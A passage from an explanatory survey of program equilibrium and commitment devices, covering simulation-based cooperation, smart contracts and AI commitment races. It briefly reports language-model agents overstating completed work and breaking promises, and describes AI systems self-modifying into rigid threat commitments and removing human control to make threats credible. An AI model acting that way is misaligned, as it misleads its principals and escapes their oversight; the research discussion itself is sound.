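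Like FairBot, it cooperates with CooperateBot, though Oesterheld told Filan that this is not so obviously a fault. A player might choose at random from a series of programs that starts with CooperateBot. The second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, and each later one tests the opponent against the one before it. Anyone who exploits CooperateBot would then lose against the others. This is a fair point about opponents who know the literature, but Oesterheld concedes that most opponents in a tournament would be less sophisticated, and that perhaps 30% of the entries would do nothing useful. Exploiting them in a principled way is difficult because it is unclear what a program should simulate to find out whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected.

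The same construction turns other strategies for repeated games into programs, provided that the strategies depend only on the opponent's last move. Each program inherits properties of its strategy, such as how much an opponent can exploit it. But the restriction rules out even some simple strategies, such as grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. Grim trigger needs the whole history, and a program that runs several simulations may again fail to halt.

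### Why three players are harder

With three players, a program that responds to both opponents has to simulate both. Each run starts two more with probability 1 − ε, which is 2 − 2ε new runs on average. If ε is below 1/2, this average is above one, and simulations start faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues show that the process then halts with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 when ε is 0.1. Raising ε above 1/2 ensures that the process halts, but the programs then cooperate without simulating their opponents most of the time.

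Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is sometimes enough. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a program can retaliate without knowing who defected first, because its defection hurts everyone else. Cooper and colleagues constructed a game in which this approach fails. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to all three players, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector and nothing to anyone else. Player 1 can cooperate, which changes nobody's payoff, or take 3 from Player 2 or Player 3 and give it to the other.

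If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If player 2 alone defects, player 2 gets 11, a gain of 5. Player 1's punishment lowers player 2's payoff by 3, and player 3 can lower it by another 3 by defecting in return. Either punishment alone leaves player 2 with 8, which is still more than cooperating gives, but both together leave player 2 with only 5.

Suppose player 1's program simulates only player 2's and sees it defect. Player 2 may be the culprit, or player 2's program may have simulated player 3's, seen it defect and retaliated. If player 1 guesses wrong, the player who was enforcing the agreement pays the fine and the culprit collects it.

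### Simulating a whole repeated game

The remedy of Cooper and colleagues is to have every program work out its own "time step" in an imaginary repeated game, and then to place the programs it simulates at earlier time steps. This requires control over their randomness. In this setting a program does not toss coins as it runs. It receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input. One list, r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, is common to all players, and each player also has a private list. Player i chooses a strategy πᵢ for the repeated game, which can use the entire history of play. The algorithm has five lines:

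1. Let T be the position, counting from 0, of the first number in the shared list that is below ε.
2. For each round t from 1 to T, carry out lines 3 and 4.
3. Go through all the players, including oneself.
4. Run each player's program with the first T + 1 − t numbers removed from the shared list, and record its action as that player's move in round t.
5. Output the action that πᵢ prescribes after these T recorded rounds.

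Suppose ε is 0.1 and the shared list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Counting from 0, the first number below 0.1 is in position 2, so T = 2. To find the moves of round 1, the program removes the first two numbers and simulates all the programs on the remaining list, which starts with 0.04. These simulated programs get T = 0, skip the loop and play their opening moves. For round 2, the program removes only 0.62. The simulated programs now get T = 1, so they simulate round 1 themselves and respond to it. The real programs respond to both rounds. Every branch stops at 0.04 because every program reads from the same list.

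Player 1 can now see who defected first and punish the right player. In a three-player game, the number of runs still at least triples with each level, so the expected running time is infinite for small ε. But nearly all of these runs are duplicates. If the program stores and reuses each result, the expected running time is polynomial in 1/ε, provided the strategies are quick to compute.

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs when they have access to shared randomness. If ε is small enough, the programs can achieve in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff. More payoffs are feasible here than in Tennenholtz's theorem, because the players can randomise jointly. In Chicken, for example, a shared random number can decide who swerves.

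The programs treat opponents that act alike in the same way, however their code is written, unless an opponent reads its private random numbers. If a simulated program does this, the simulation records a special mark instead of the program's action, and the other programs may punish it. Oesterheld agreed with Filan that players might not easily settle on this rule, because some private randomness is innocent, such as choosing a random password.

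The results also assume that the programs halt. If a program loops forever, any program that runs it also never halts, and the payoffs are undefined. A program must also be able to choose the random numbers that a simulated opponent receives, which is impossible if the opponent can get them from another source, such as the computer's clock. The players must use the same shared list and the same ε for the programs to match a repeated game exactly. If their values of ε differ, the programs still halt, but the folk theorem no longer applies. The players have much less to agree on than with CliqueBot, which requires them to agree on its exact text, but more than with the original two-player program.

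### Without shared randomness

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program can only pass its own random numbers to the programs it simulates, so each program simulates a different history. One program may find a defection in its simulation and punish it, while another finds only cooperation and continues to cooperate.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the damage with a game in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. Any two pirates who both hire a lawyer can force a split of 9 each, whatever the third does, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

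Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout any one tree of simulations. A given opponent then sees her defect in every round or in none. Each opponent sees her defect with probability 3/4, independently of what the other opponent sees and of what she really does, so when she really defects, both opponents hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. She averages 10.75 if they retaliate by hiring lawyers, and about 10.66 if they retaliate by defecting. Both are more than the 10 she would get from full cooperation, so these programs can't sustain it.

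Leaving aside borderline cases, a set of payoffs is achievable if no player can profit from deviating with probability q when each of the others independently retaliates with probability q. This is more demanding than Tennenholtz's condition, under which retaliation is certain. The two conditions are equivalent when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, because it then doesn't matter whether the punishments coincide. The three-player punishment game has payoffs of this form. If player 2 defects with probability q, the gain is 5q and the expected loss is at least 6q(1 − ε), so cooperation is stable for ε below 1/6.

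Other uses of simulation can sustain outcomes that the generalised ε-grounded programs can't sustain without shared randomness. Suppose player 1 has 3 and may keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to 6. Player 2 can then keep everything or return 4. Let player 2's program always return 4, and let player 1's program run it twice with independent random numbers and send the money only if both runs return 4. If player 2's program instead returned 4 with probability p, player 2 would average p²(6 − 4p), which is highest at p = 1. With a single run, the average would be p(6 − 4p), and player 2 would do better to return 4 only three quarters of the time, averaging 2.25 instead of 2.

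However, Cooper and colleagues prove that programs cannot recover Tennenholtz's full theorem if they use the others' code only by running it and nobody punishes by refusing to halt. The pirates are again the counterexample. A program's depth is the number of levels in its tree of simulations, which varies with its random numbers. If pirate 1 defects only at depth t or more, the others can detect this only at depth t + 1 or more.

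Choose the largest t for which pirate 1 reaches depth t with probability P of at least 3/4, and let her defect whenever she does. Retaliating by defecting won't deter her, because she would still average at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5. The others must therefore hire lawyers. Let s be the probability that pirate 2 reaches depth t + 1 and can see the defection. Even if pirate 3 always sees it, she gains 4 when she defects and pirate 2 misses it, and loses 1 whenever both lawyers appear. Deterring her requires

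4P(1 − s) − s ≤ 0,

which means that s is at least 4P/(4P + 1), and so at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could then defect at depth t + 1 or more. By the same calculation, deterring him requires pirate 1 to reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t. Some pirate can always profit by defecting at a depth that the others see too rarely.

### A simulation that everyone watches

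Separate simulations cause the difficulty, so one solution is to run a single simulation that all the agents share. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study a device that obtains both agents' code, simulates their interaction and shows them the result before they act.

One such simulation doesn't lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because agents who have just watched it know that they are in the real game and defect. The simulated agents must therefore also have access to the device, and so must the agents they simulate. To prevent an endless chain, the device refuses each request with some fixed probability, such as 1%. An agent who has watched seven nested simulations can't tell whether it is real or part of an eighth.

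Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one with discounting. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real interaction to the last, the only one that counts for payoffs. If both agents play grim trigger and the device refuses with probability ε, an agent who defects is real with probability ε and gets 5. Otherwise its defection appears on the screen one level up, everyone above defects, and the real agent gets 1. The average payoff from defecting is 1 + 4ε, so cooperation is stable as long as ε is at most 1/2. The limit for the ε-grounded program was 1/3 because a deviator could defect in reality while the opponent was watching a different run.

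The folk theorem for repeated games also holds here for any number of players, with the same drawbacks. Agents can use grim trigger for extortion, for example by demanding that the other agent accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Some equilibria are worse for a player than the ordinary outcome of the base game. Kovarik and colleagues expect little harm in practice, because players have to hand their decisions to agents that the device can simulate, and would do so only if they expected to gain. That is plausible if players know in advance which equilibrium their agents will play. A strict limit on the number of simulations also undermines cooperation. An agent that has seen the maximum number knows that it is not being simulated and defects, and cooperation then unravels as it does in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round.

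Simulation-based cooperation depends on agents being unable to tell simulation from reality. This is easy to arrange if two donors each give a trusted third party a short program that takes the simulated donations as input and outputs an amount. It is much harder if the agents must pay from their owners' online bank accounts, because the third party would then have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

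### When only one side can simulate

Often only one party can simulate the other, and doing so takes money or effort. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, assume that the simulator learns the other's exact action and then plays a best reply. Under this assumption, simulation can't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best reply is always to defect, but it can help when the obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated party.

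In one example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI assistant made by a company called Bobble. Each side earns $25,000 if Bobble cooperates, but if it defects, it takes $150,000 and Alice loses her money. Without simulation, Alice declines and both sides earn nothing. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant first, there is a new equilibrium in which she does so five times in six and otherwise trusts it without simulating, while Bobble defects 7% of the time. Alice then earns $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000.

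Lowering the cost of simulation makes Bobble defect less often, but as long as some cost remains, it doesn't make Alice simulate more often. She simulates just often enough to leave Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on her costs. Kovařík and colleagues prove that a low enough simulation cost creates an equilibrium that is better for both players in essentially every game where both would gain if the simulated player could credibly commit to an action. They add that Bobble must not be able to hand over fake code or change it afterwards.

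In other games simulation does harm. In a zero-sum game it can only help the simulator. It can also hurt the simulator, even when it is free and voluntary:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Column always does better by playing left, so Row plays down and gets 2. If Row can simulate Column, there is another equilibrium in which Column plays right, knowing that Row will see this and play up. Row then gets only 1.

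Simulation hurts both sides when cooperation depends on privacy. Suppose two people can start a profitable business together, and one of them will then protect her share with a password. If the other can easily simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to start the business.

In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) consider a weaker simulator, who learns the probabilities of the other party's actions but not the outcome of the random draw. Simulation then no longer helps in a simple trust game. Suppose cooperation earns each side $20,000 and defection moves $100,000 from Alice to Bob. Bob can submit a robot that cooperates just over five times in six. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she does slightly better to trust the robot than to walk away, but her expected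 profit is less than the simulation cost. She therefore has no reason to simulate, and walks away as before.

The benefit returns if Alice can also choose to trust Bob partially, with lower profits and smaller losses. If Bob's robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice switches to partial trust, which is worse for Bob. He therefore keeps the robot's cooperation rate high enough for her to recover the cost of simulating. The weaker form of simulation also solves the password problem, because knowing that someone picks a password at random doesn't help you guess it.

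## Conditional commitments without shared source code

People make conditional commitments without reading any code. A shop that advertises "we match any competitor's price" ties its price to those of other shops. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a general model of such arrangements, with programs as one example.

### Commitment devices

A commitment device is anything a player picks before the game that then determines the player's action, such as an advertisement, an agent or a contract. Its response function specifies that action for each device the opponent might pick. The players pick devices simultaneously, and the resulting actions determine their payoffs in the base game.

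Suppose two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each would have to be $50 below the other. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting each commitment device respond only to the opponent's device, not to the action that device selects. An advertisement then consists of a posted price and a rule that applies to the other shop's posted price, so both shops sell at $450. Their approach replaces Nigel Howard's hierarchy of games with a single round of choices.

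Kalai and colleagues also describe a divorce structured as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types. Both spouses hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium for the same reason that two CliqueBots are. Either spouse may also appear without a lawyer, in which case the other side's lawyer can't tell in advance whether that spouse plans to cooperate. Kalai and colleagues call commitment devices like this voluntary, because a player can always decline to commit and play the original game.

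Their folk theorem covers more payoffs than Tennenholtz's. The difference shows in this game:

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The best fair arrangement is to toss a coin to decide who relinquishes, which gives each player an expected payoff of 5. Tennenholtz's programs randomise independently, so sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish, and the highest equal expected payoff they can give the players is 3.125.

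Kalai and colleagues reach 5 without a trusted coin. Each device contains a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two plans match, the devices add the numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw an outcome from the plan. Here, Column could relinquish if the result is below 0.5, and Row could relinquish otherwise. If either player picks a number uniformly at random, the result is uniformly random whatever number the other picks, so the other cannot bias it. If the plans differ, both devices play their fallbacks, which the players choose to hold each other to the minimax payoff. In any finite two-player game, equilibria of this kind produce every individually rational payoff pair that joint randomisation can achieve.

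The players still have to name the same plan. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a property sale, which goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same contract. They think parties who can talk beforehand are fairly likely to do so, but their theorem doesn't model that discussion.

### Revealing a secret only to those who reciprocate

The theorem also assumes that the players know everything about the game. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) drops this assumption. Its main example is a war that both sides would rather avoid.

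Two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 proposes a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. For illustration, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and country 2 wins with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Only country 2 knows its army's strength. It expects 0.5 from war if strong and 0.2 if weak, and accepts any offer at least that large. The formula in the workshop version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), implies that country 1 does best to offer 0.2 if it thinks the chance of a strong army is below 60%. War then follows whenever the army is strong, leaving country 1 with 0.3 and country 2 with 0.5 on average, although both would have done better with a split such as 0.4 and 0.6.

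A strong country would normally prove its strength. Refusing inspection would therefore look like an admission of weakness, and every country's strength would eventually be revealed. But suppose inspectors would also discover which of two sites is country 2's weak point. Country 1 won't attack without knowing the site, because it would lose more by guessing wrong than it would gain by guessing right. Once it knows the site, it will offer 0.5 and attack anyway. Country 2 would end up with less than it expects from war, so it refuses inspection.

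Country 2 can solve this by committing to admit inspectors if and only if country 1 has committed to offer 0.6 to a strong country 2 and not to exploit the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 0.6 and country 1 gets 0.4, and both avoid the losses from fighting.

The inspection is essential because a weak country would otherwise claim to be strong. An earlier theorem, in Forges's *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), gave players no way to verify such claims, so it covered only incentive-compatible payoffs, meaning those where no player gains by lying about private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices remove that restriction.

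Each of their devices has two rules, one for choosing an action and one for deciding which players learn its owner's secret. In the equilibrium they construct, everyone submits an agreed device. It discloses its owner's secret to each player who has submitted the same device, and if everyone has, it plays its owner's part of the target. If one player deviates, the others still share their secrets with each other but not with the deviator, and use them to choose a punishment. The punishment may work only if the deviator doesn't know these secrets.

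By the theorem, these devices can achieve any feasible payoffs that are interim individually rational, meaning that each player, knowing only their own secret, expects at least as much as they could get while the others punish them in this way. Each player must be able to prove their exact secret or reveal nothing, but be unable to fake a secret. The players must also start from the same probabilities for each other's secrets, see each other's devices, and share a random signal that they trust.

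The guaranteed minimum is low, so the theorem doesn't imply that everyone gains from having the devices. Suppose country 1 puts the chance of a strong army at 40%. Without devices it averages 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.60. One equilibrium the theorem allows with devices gives country 2 a share of 0.3 when weak and 0.6 when strong. Country 1 then averages 0.58, and accepts this only because country 2 has committed to war otherwise. The theorem also allows an equilibrium in which a weak country 2 still gets 0.2, country 1 averages 0.64, and nobody is worse off than before.

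These devices also recognise only exact copies, as CliqueBot does. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extended the ε-grounded FairBot to private information. Their program chooses whether to disclose its information and which action to take. It normally discloses and cooperates only if the others do the same in simulation. With a small probability ε, a shared random signal makes the programs at one level of simulation disclose or cooperate without further checks. The regress of simulations ends when this happens at two levels in a row. The signal doesn't reveal how deep the simulation is, so a program can't detect whether it is being simulated.

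The result is an approximate equilibrium. If ū is the highest payoff in the game, a player can gain at most ū((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) by deviating, which is about 2% of ū when ε is 0.01. The program also sometimes punishes a player who would have cooperated, because it has to cut some simulations short.

Sharing code creates a new difficulty here, since a reader may find the private information in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy's code separate from that information. Alternatively, AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies read each other in full and report only what the devices permit. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the framework as an idealised standard, which no institution or AI system at the time could meet.

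### Contracts that run themselves

A smart contract is closer to something players can use now. It is a program that runs automatically on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold money, anyone can read it, and nobody can change it once its owner has deployed it.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, use smart contracts to make promises that respond to the other players' actions, which Kalai and colleagues ruled out. Each player deposits money and submits a reaction function, which gives that player's action for every combination of the others' actions. A coordinating contract then searches for a fixed point, a set of actions that agrees with every reaction function, and carries it out. With two players and two actions each, a player has only four possible reaction functions, whereas the number of possible programs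 is infinite.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of "do what the other does" still have two fixed points, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that each player judges the submitted reaction functions by the fixed point that player likes best. Both prefer mutual cooperation, so it counts as the result. This assumption is reasonable if the coordinating contract is written to pick the better fixed point, but the reaction functions alone don't determine which one is picked.

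Players in the model also prefer every outcome to having no fixed point. With four or more players, this makes every outcome an equilibrium, however bad, because the others can choose reaction functions that leave no fixed point if one player deviates. Gudmundsson and Hougaard call that construction highly artificial and look for more sensible rules. For example, when players invest in a public good, each can promise to match the average of the others' investments, rounded down. Full investment by everyone is then an equilibrium, because if one player invests nothing, the others' investments also fall to zero and there is nobody to free-ride on.

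### Absolute commitments and the first mover

In these models the players submit their commitments simultaneously, but on a blockchain one contract may come before another. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) represents a contract as a cut in the tree of possible moves that removes some of its owner's later options. Players deploy contracts in a fixed order, and an earlier contract's cuts can depend on later contracts. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) calls such contracts absolute commitments because their owners can't revoke them and they can depend on the content of other commitments.

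In the simplest example, Bob has a coin and decides whether to give it to Alice, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, Bob keeps the coin because Alice would never carry out a threat to do so. If she first deploys a contract that triggers annihilation unless she gets the coin, Bob hands it over.

Their submarine example adds a second commitment. A new British prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Ordering retaliation deters an attack only if the enemy knows about the order. Suppose the enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if Britain has ordered retaliation. Ordering retaliation would then trigger an attack, and forbidding it would leave Britain defenceless. If Britain commits first, it can instead announce that it will forgo retaliation if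 the enemy does too, and otherwise attack pre-emptively. The enemy complies, and the submarines can return to port.

Going first is never a disadvantage in this model, because a player can always deploy an empty contract, but going later can make a commitment useless. Landis and Schwartzbach describe a three-player game in which one player threatens a second at the expense of a third. The third player can block the threat by committing first to a response that makes it harmless. If the third player commits last, the others know they will do what is best for themselves at that point, and the threat succeeds.

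A game is Stackelberg resilient if such commitments leave its equilibrium payoffs unchanged, whatever order the players commit in. (Heinrich von Stackelberg modelled markets in which a leading firm commits first.) A game is trivially resilient if its equilibrium is already every player's favourite outcome. A game that is resilient when a given number of players can commit is also resilient when fewer can, but it may not be when more can. Resilience is easy to check in two-player games where every move is visible, but checking it in general is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

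Landis and Schwartzbach show that similar designs can differ in this respect by comparing two escrow contracts, which hold a buyer's payment during a sale. Suppose the buyer values an item at 100, the price is 50, and the first contract requires an extra deposit of 30. Normally the buyer accepts delivery and ends up 50 ahead. But the seller can commit to sending a wrong item unless the buyer has committed to disputing delivery of the right one. The buyer then loses the deposit and ends up only 20 ahead, which is still better than no sale. The seller earns the same either way, so the attack requires a seller who likes harming the buyer. The second contract is resilient because it sends disputes to an outside judge who sometimes errs, so a seller who provokes a false dispute risks losing the payment.

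### Tampering and misread signals

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) argues that many schemes for cooperation between AI systems rely on a central mediator, who may take bribes or collude. It proposes replacing the mediator with cryptography and smart contracts, and testing AI agents on existing blockchains, where real money gives opponents a reason to cheat.

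Sun and colleagues concede that blockchains have strategic mediators too. Whoever decides the order of transactions can see other users' commitments, simulate the result, and insert a profitable transaction just before or after them. Users also need assurance that a commitment will run as promised. Cryptographic proofs can provide this, but in 2023 they worked only for neural networks up to about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and made them 10 to 20 times slower to run. Most deployed systems instead detect cheating and punish it afterwards. This fails when cheating once earns more than the penalty, and the paper cites an incident that cost $20 million.

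A commitment program can also run as agreed but on false inputs. In Sun and colleagues' traffic example, a random signal tells two cars at a junction how to proceed. A driver who obeys averages about 4.3, but would get 7 every time by bribing the signal's sender to always say "you go fast, the other stops". No single signal would prove the cheating, because the signals are supposed to be random. When the signal says "proceed with caution, the other stops", obeying is worth 6 and going fast is worth 7. The drivers could commit to destroying more than 1 if they disobey, or let their cars check that they run the same program. But a driver whose car mistakes "caution" for "fast" still gains, and an owner might modify the car to do so. Sun and colleagues doubt that inspecting the program would be enough, since the other driver may also need to check its inputs up to the moment it acts.

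### Enforcement, visibility and a common language

Outside a blockchain, somebody has to enforce a conditional commitment. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that legal contracts leave cases unspecified and cost money to enforce, while reputation requires accurate monitoring and patient players. An AI agent's promise is a weak substitute for enforcement, since work cited in *Empty Commitments* (2026) finds language-model agents overstating what they have completed and breaking public promises for gain. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system in which both sides sign a formal contract and a checker must verify a proof of compliance before it executes each action. The system can hold a payment until the agent proves that the work is finished, then release it without the client's approval. The contract's terms hold even if the agent is malicious, and nobody has to inspect its reasoning.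 The parties still have to trust whoever runs the checker, but that job is much narrower than that of a mediator who chooses the outcome.

The other side must also be able to see the commitment before acting on it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. A public contract is easier to reveal because it contains only the promise, so the agent can keep the rest of its strategy and code private. But this helps only if the contract controls everything that matters to the deal. An escrow contract, for example, controls a deposit but not what the seller puts in the parcel.

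Finally, the parties need a common language for their conditions. In the price example of Kalai and colleagues, the newspaper has to reject advertisements too vague to determine a price. For neural networks, DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents will understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. Written contracts are one way around this problem. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts in a game that combines bargaining with moving towards a goal. Some contracts were compiled to code, while others stayed in ordinary language and had to be interpreted later. The contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved. Ordinary language can express almost any condition, but somebody then has to decide whether it has been met,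 and the parties may disagree about that.

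## Commitment races

In the models of commitment described so far, the players commit either simultaneously or in an order fixed in advance, as on a blockchain, where going first is often an advantage. If the players can choose when to commit, each may try to commit before the other, and before thinking carefully. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that advanced AI systems could get caught in such a race, with disastrous results.

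Parts of the idea are much older. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) treated the power to bind oneself as a source of bargaining strength. Vincent Crawford formalized Schelling's account in 1982. Kokotajlo added the claim that agents commit before they learn about each other because they may gain by doing so.

### Kokotajlo's argument

The argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely for their expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than usual. They don't care how a situation came about, so if someone has deliberately left them with only bad options, they take the least bad one.

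Kokotajlo infers that such agents are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats when resisting would be worse for them. Concern for reputation usually limits both behaviors. A child who hands over lunch money, for example, can expect to face the same demand again. But reputation may not be enough when the stakes are very high, or when an agent doesn't expect to meet others who would exploit its weakness. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do.

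Who commits "first" depends on what each agent knows when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent adapts to the commitments it knows about, and it can learn of a commitment by predicting it as well as by seeing it. Just thinking hard about a rival may therefore weaken an agent's position, because the agent may conclude that the rival will be stubborn and decide to yield. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early.

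Two agents that commit without knowing about each other may make incompatible commitments. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both reasonable accounts of a fair deal. Nash's maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose Row and Column are dividing 100 units of a resource, get nothing if they disagree, and Column has no use for more than 50. Nash's solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Row about 67 and Column about 33, which is two thirds of the most each could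 get. If Row insists on 67 and Column on 50, both get nothing, even though each believes it is only defending itself against an unfair deal.

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argued that they might not be rare among AI systems, because an AI system could adopt a devastating commitment just by altering its code and could more easily prove that it had done so. He added that some AI systems might be harder to retaliate against. He called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" and was not certain that the problem was a big one.

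### Dividing 100

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Suppose the resource is worth 100, and each system can either lock in a demand for 60 or accept 40.

| | Column accepts 40 | Column demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row accepts 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **Row demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

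Let p be the probability that Column has already locked in 60 without Row having seen it. Row gets 40 for certain by accepting, and 60(1 − p) on average by committing. Committing pays when

60(1 − p) > 40,

which means that p is below 1/3.

Now suppose that each system needs an hour to verify what the other has done. Row commits to its demand at 12:00. At 12:30, Column can't yet see this and estimates a 1/5 chance that Row has committed. Column's expected payoff from committing is 48, so it commits too. Column discovers Row's commitment at 1:00, Row discovers Column's at 1:30, and both get nothing. With instant verification, Column would have seen Row's commitment and accepted 40.

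Column could wait to act until it has checked whether Row has committed. But if Row knows that Column always checks first, Row can safely commit, and Column gets only 40. If Row knows that Column never checks, committing early gives Row no influence over Column, so Column can benefit from not knowing what Row has done.

The example also shows that a race is most dangerous when each agent underestimates how likely the other is to commit. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commits with probability 1/3, so they clash with probability 1/9 and average 40 each, no more than they could have had by accepting. If each instead believes that the other commits with probability only 1/5, both commit and a clash is certain.

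### Cooperation and coercion

Credible commitments help with both cooperation and coercion. An AI system that could credibly commit to erasing confidential information would be easier to trust than a person, who can't forget at will. But ransomware also works better if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's files after payment. A government with AI-controlled weapons could make credible threats with complicated conditions.

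A threat is most credible when nobody can call it off, which gives its maker a reason to remove human control. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated its leaders. A false alarm in such a system could start the war it was meant to deter. Leaving a person in charge doesn't always prevent such errors. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

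Derek Parfit described the same danger in 1984 in a story about two people on a desert island. One becomes the sort of person who always carries out threats, and uses a bomb to force the other to work. The other escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which makes threats pointless. But one day the first person forgets this, demands a coconut and threatens to explode the bomb. The other refuses and both die, even though each disposition made sense when its owner adopted it.

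Restricting where AI systems may make binding commitments, or letting the parties renegotiate them, would reduce these dangers. If each AI agent had a lasting identity, reputation systems could provide some of the same trust without a binding device. Reputation can also support threats, but to become feared an agent has to carry out threats even when doing so harms its own interests, and others may punish it for this.

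### Backing down and refusing to look

An escape clause could prevent a clash between incompatible commitments, but DiGiovanni objects that it invites exploitation. Row could commit to demanding 60 unless it verifies that Column has made an incompatible commitment, in which case Row accepts 40. If Column knows about the clause, it can demand 60 without risk. Row may foresee this and leave the clause out. If both players include the clause, they avoid the clash, but each would do better to drop it while the other keeps it, so the choice of whether to include it is again a game like Chicken.

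More elaborate conditions might help. For example, an agent could make its commitment depend on what it knew at the time, so that new information releases the agent from it. Kokotajlo replied that finding the right exceptions takes a lot of thought, and that while working on them, the agent may realise that some rival will threaten it whatever it does, and add an exception that amounts to surrender.

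A driver in Chicken could also put on a blindfold, since removing the steering wheel has no effect on an opponent who can't see it. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to remove the wheel. But as Kokotajlo pointed out, wearing a blindfold is much like a commitment, because the wearer has decided to act on existing beliefs. If each driver wrongly expects the other to swerve, they still crash.

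Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed an alternative to standard decision theory, argued that only foolish agents would get into commitment races. He proposed refusing unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose an even split of the 100 is fair and a rival demands 60. The other agent accepts with probability slightly below 5/6, so the rival averages slightly less than 50, however early it commits to demanding 60.

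This policy works well against a rival who chooses demands based on how others will respond. It is less helpful if the rival has already bound itself to demand 60, perhaps because it expected most opponents to give in or because it considers 60 its fair share. The two sides then refuse each other's offers and both lose. In the earlier example, where one side could use only 50 units, it is also unclear which split the policy should protect.

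Kokotajlo agreed that a truly rational agent would probably handle such cases well. But he doubted that every AI system would reason this way, because under standard accounts of rationality an agent should choose the best response to whatever it faces. Designers might build in that rule, or a system might adopt it early, before it is wise enough to see the problem.

### Updateless decision theory

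Updateless decision theory might seem to remove the need to commit early. Suppose a stranger will toss a fair coin. On heads, he will ask you for $100. On tails, he will give you $1,000 if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a promise to pay is worth $450 on average. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses you $100, so an ordinary agent refuses. An updateless agent pays even if it never promised to, because it follows the policy that looked best before it saw the coin.

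Such an agent gets the benefit of a commitment without having made one, so it may be able to take its time learning about its rivals and then act as it would have committed to act.

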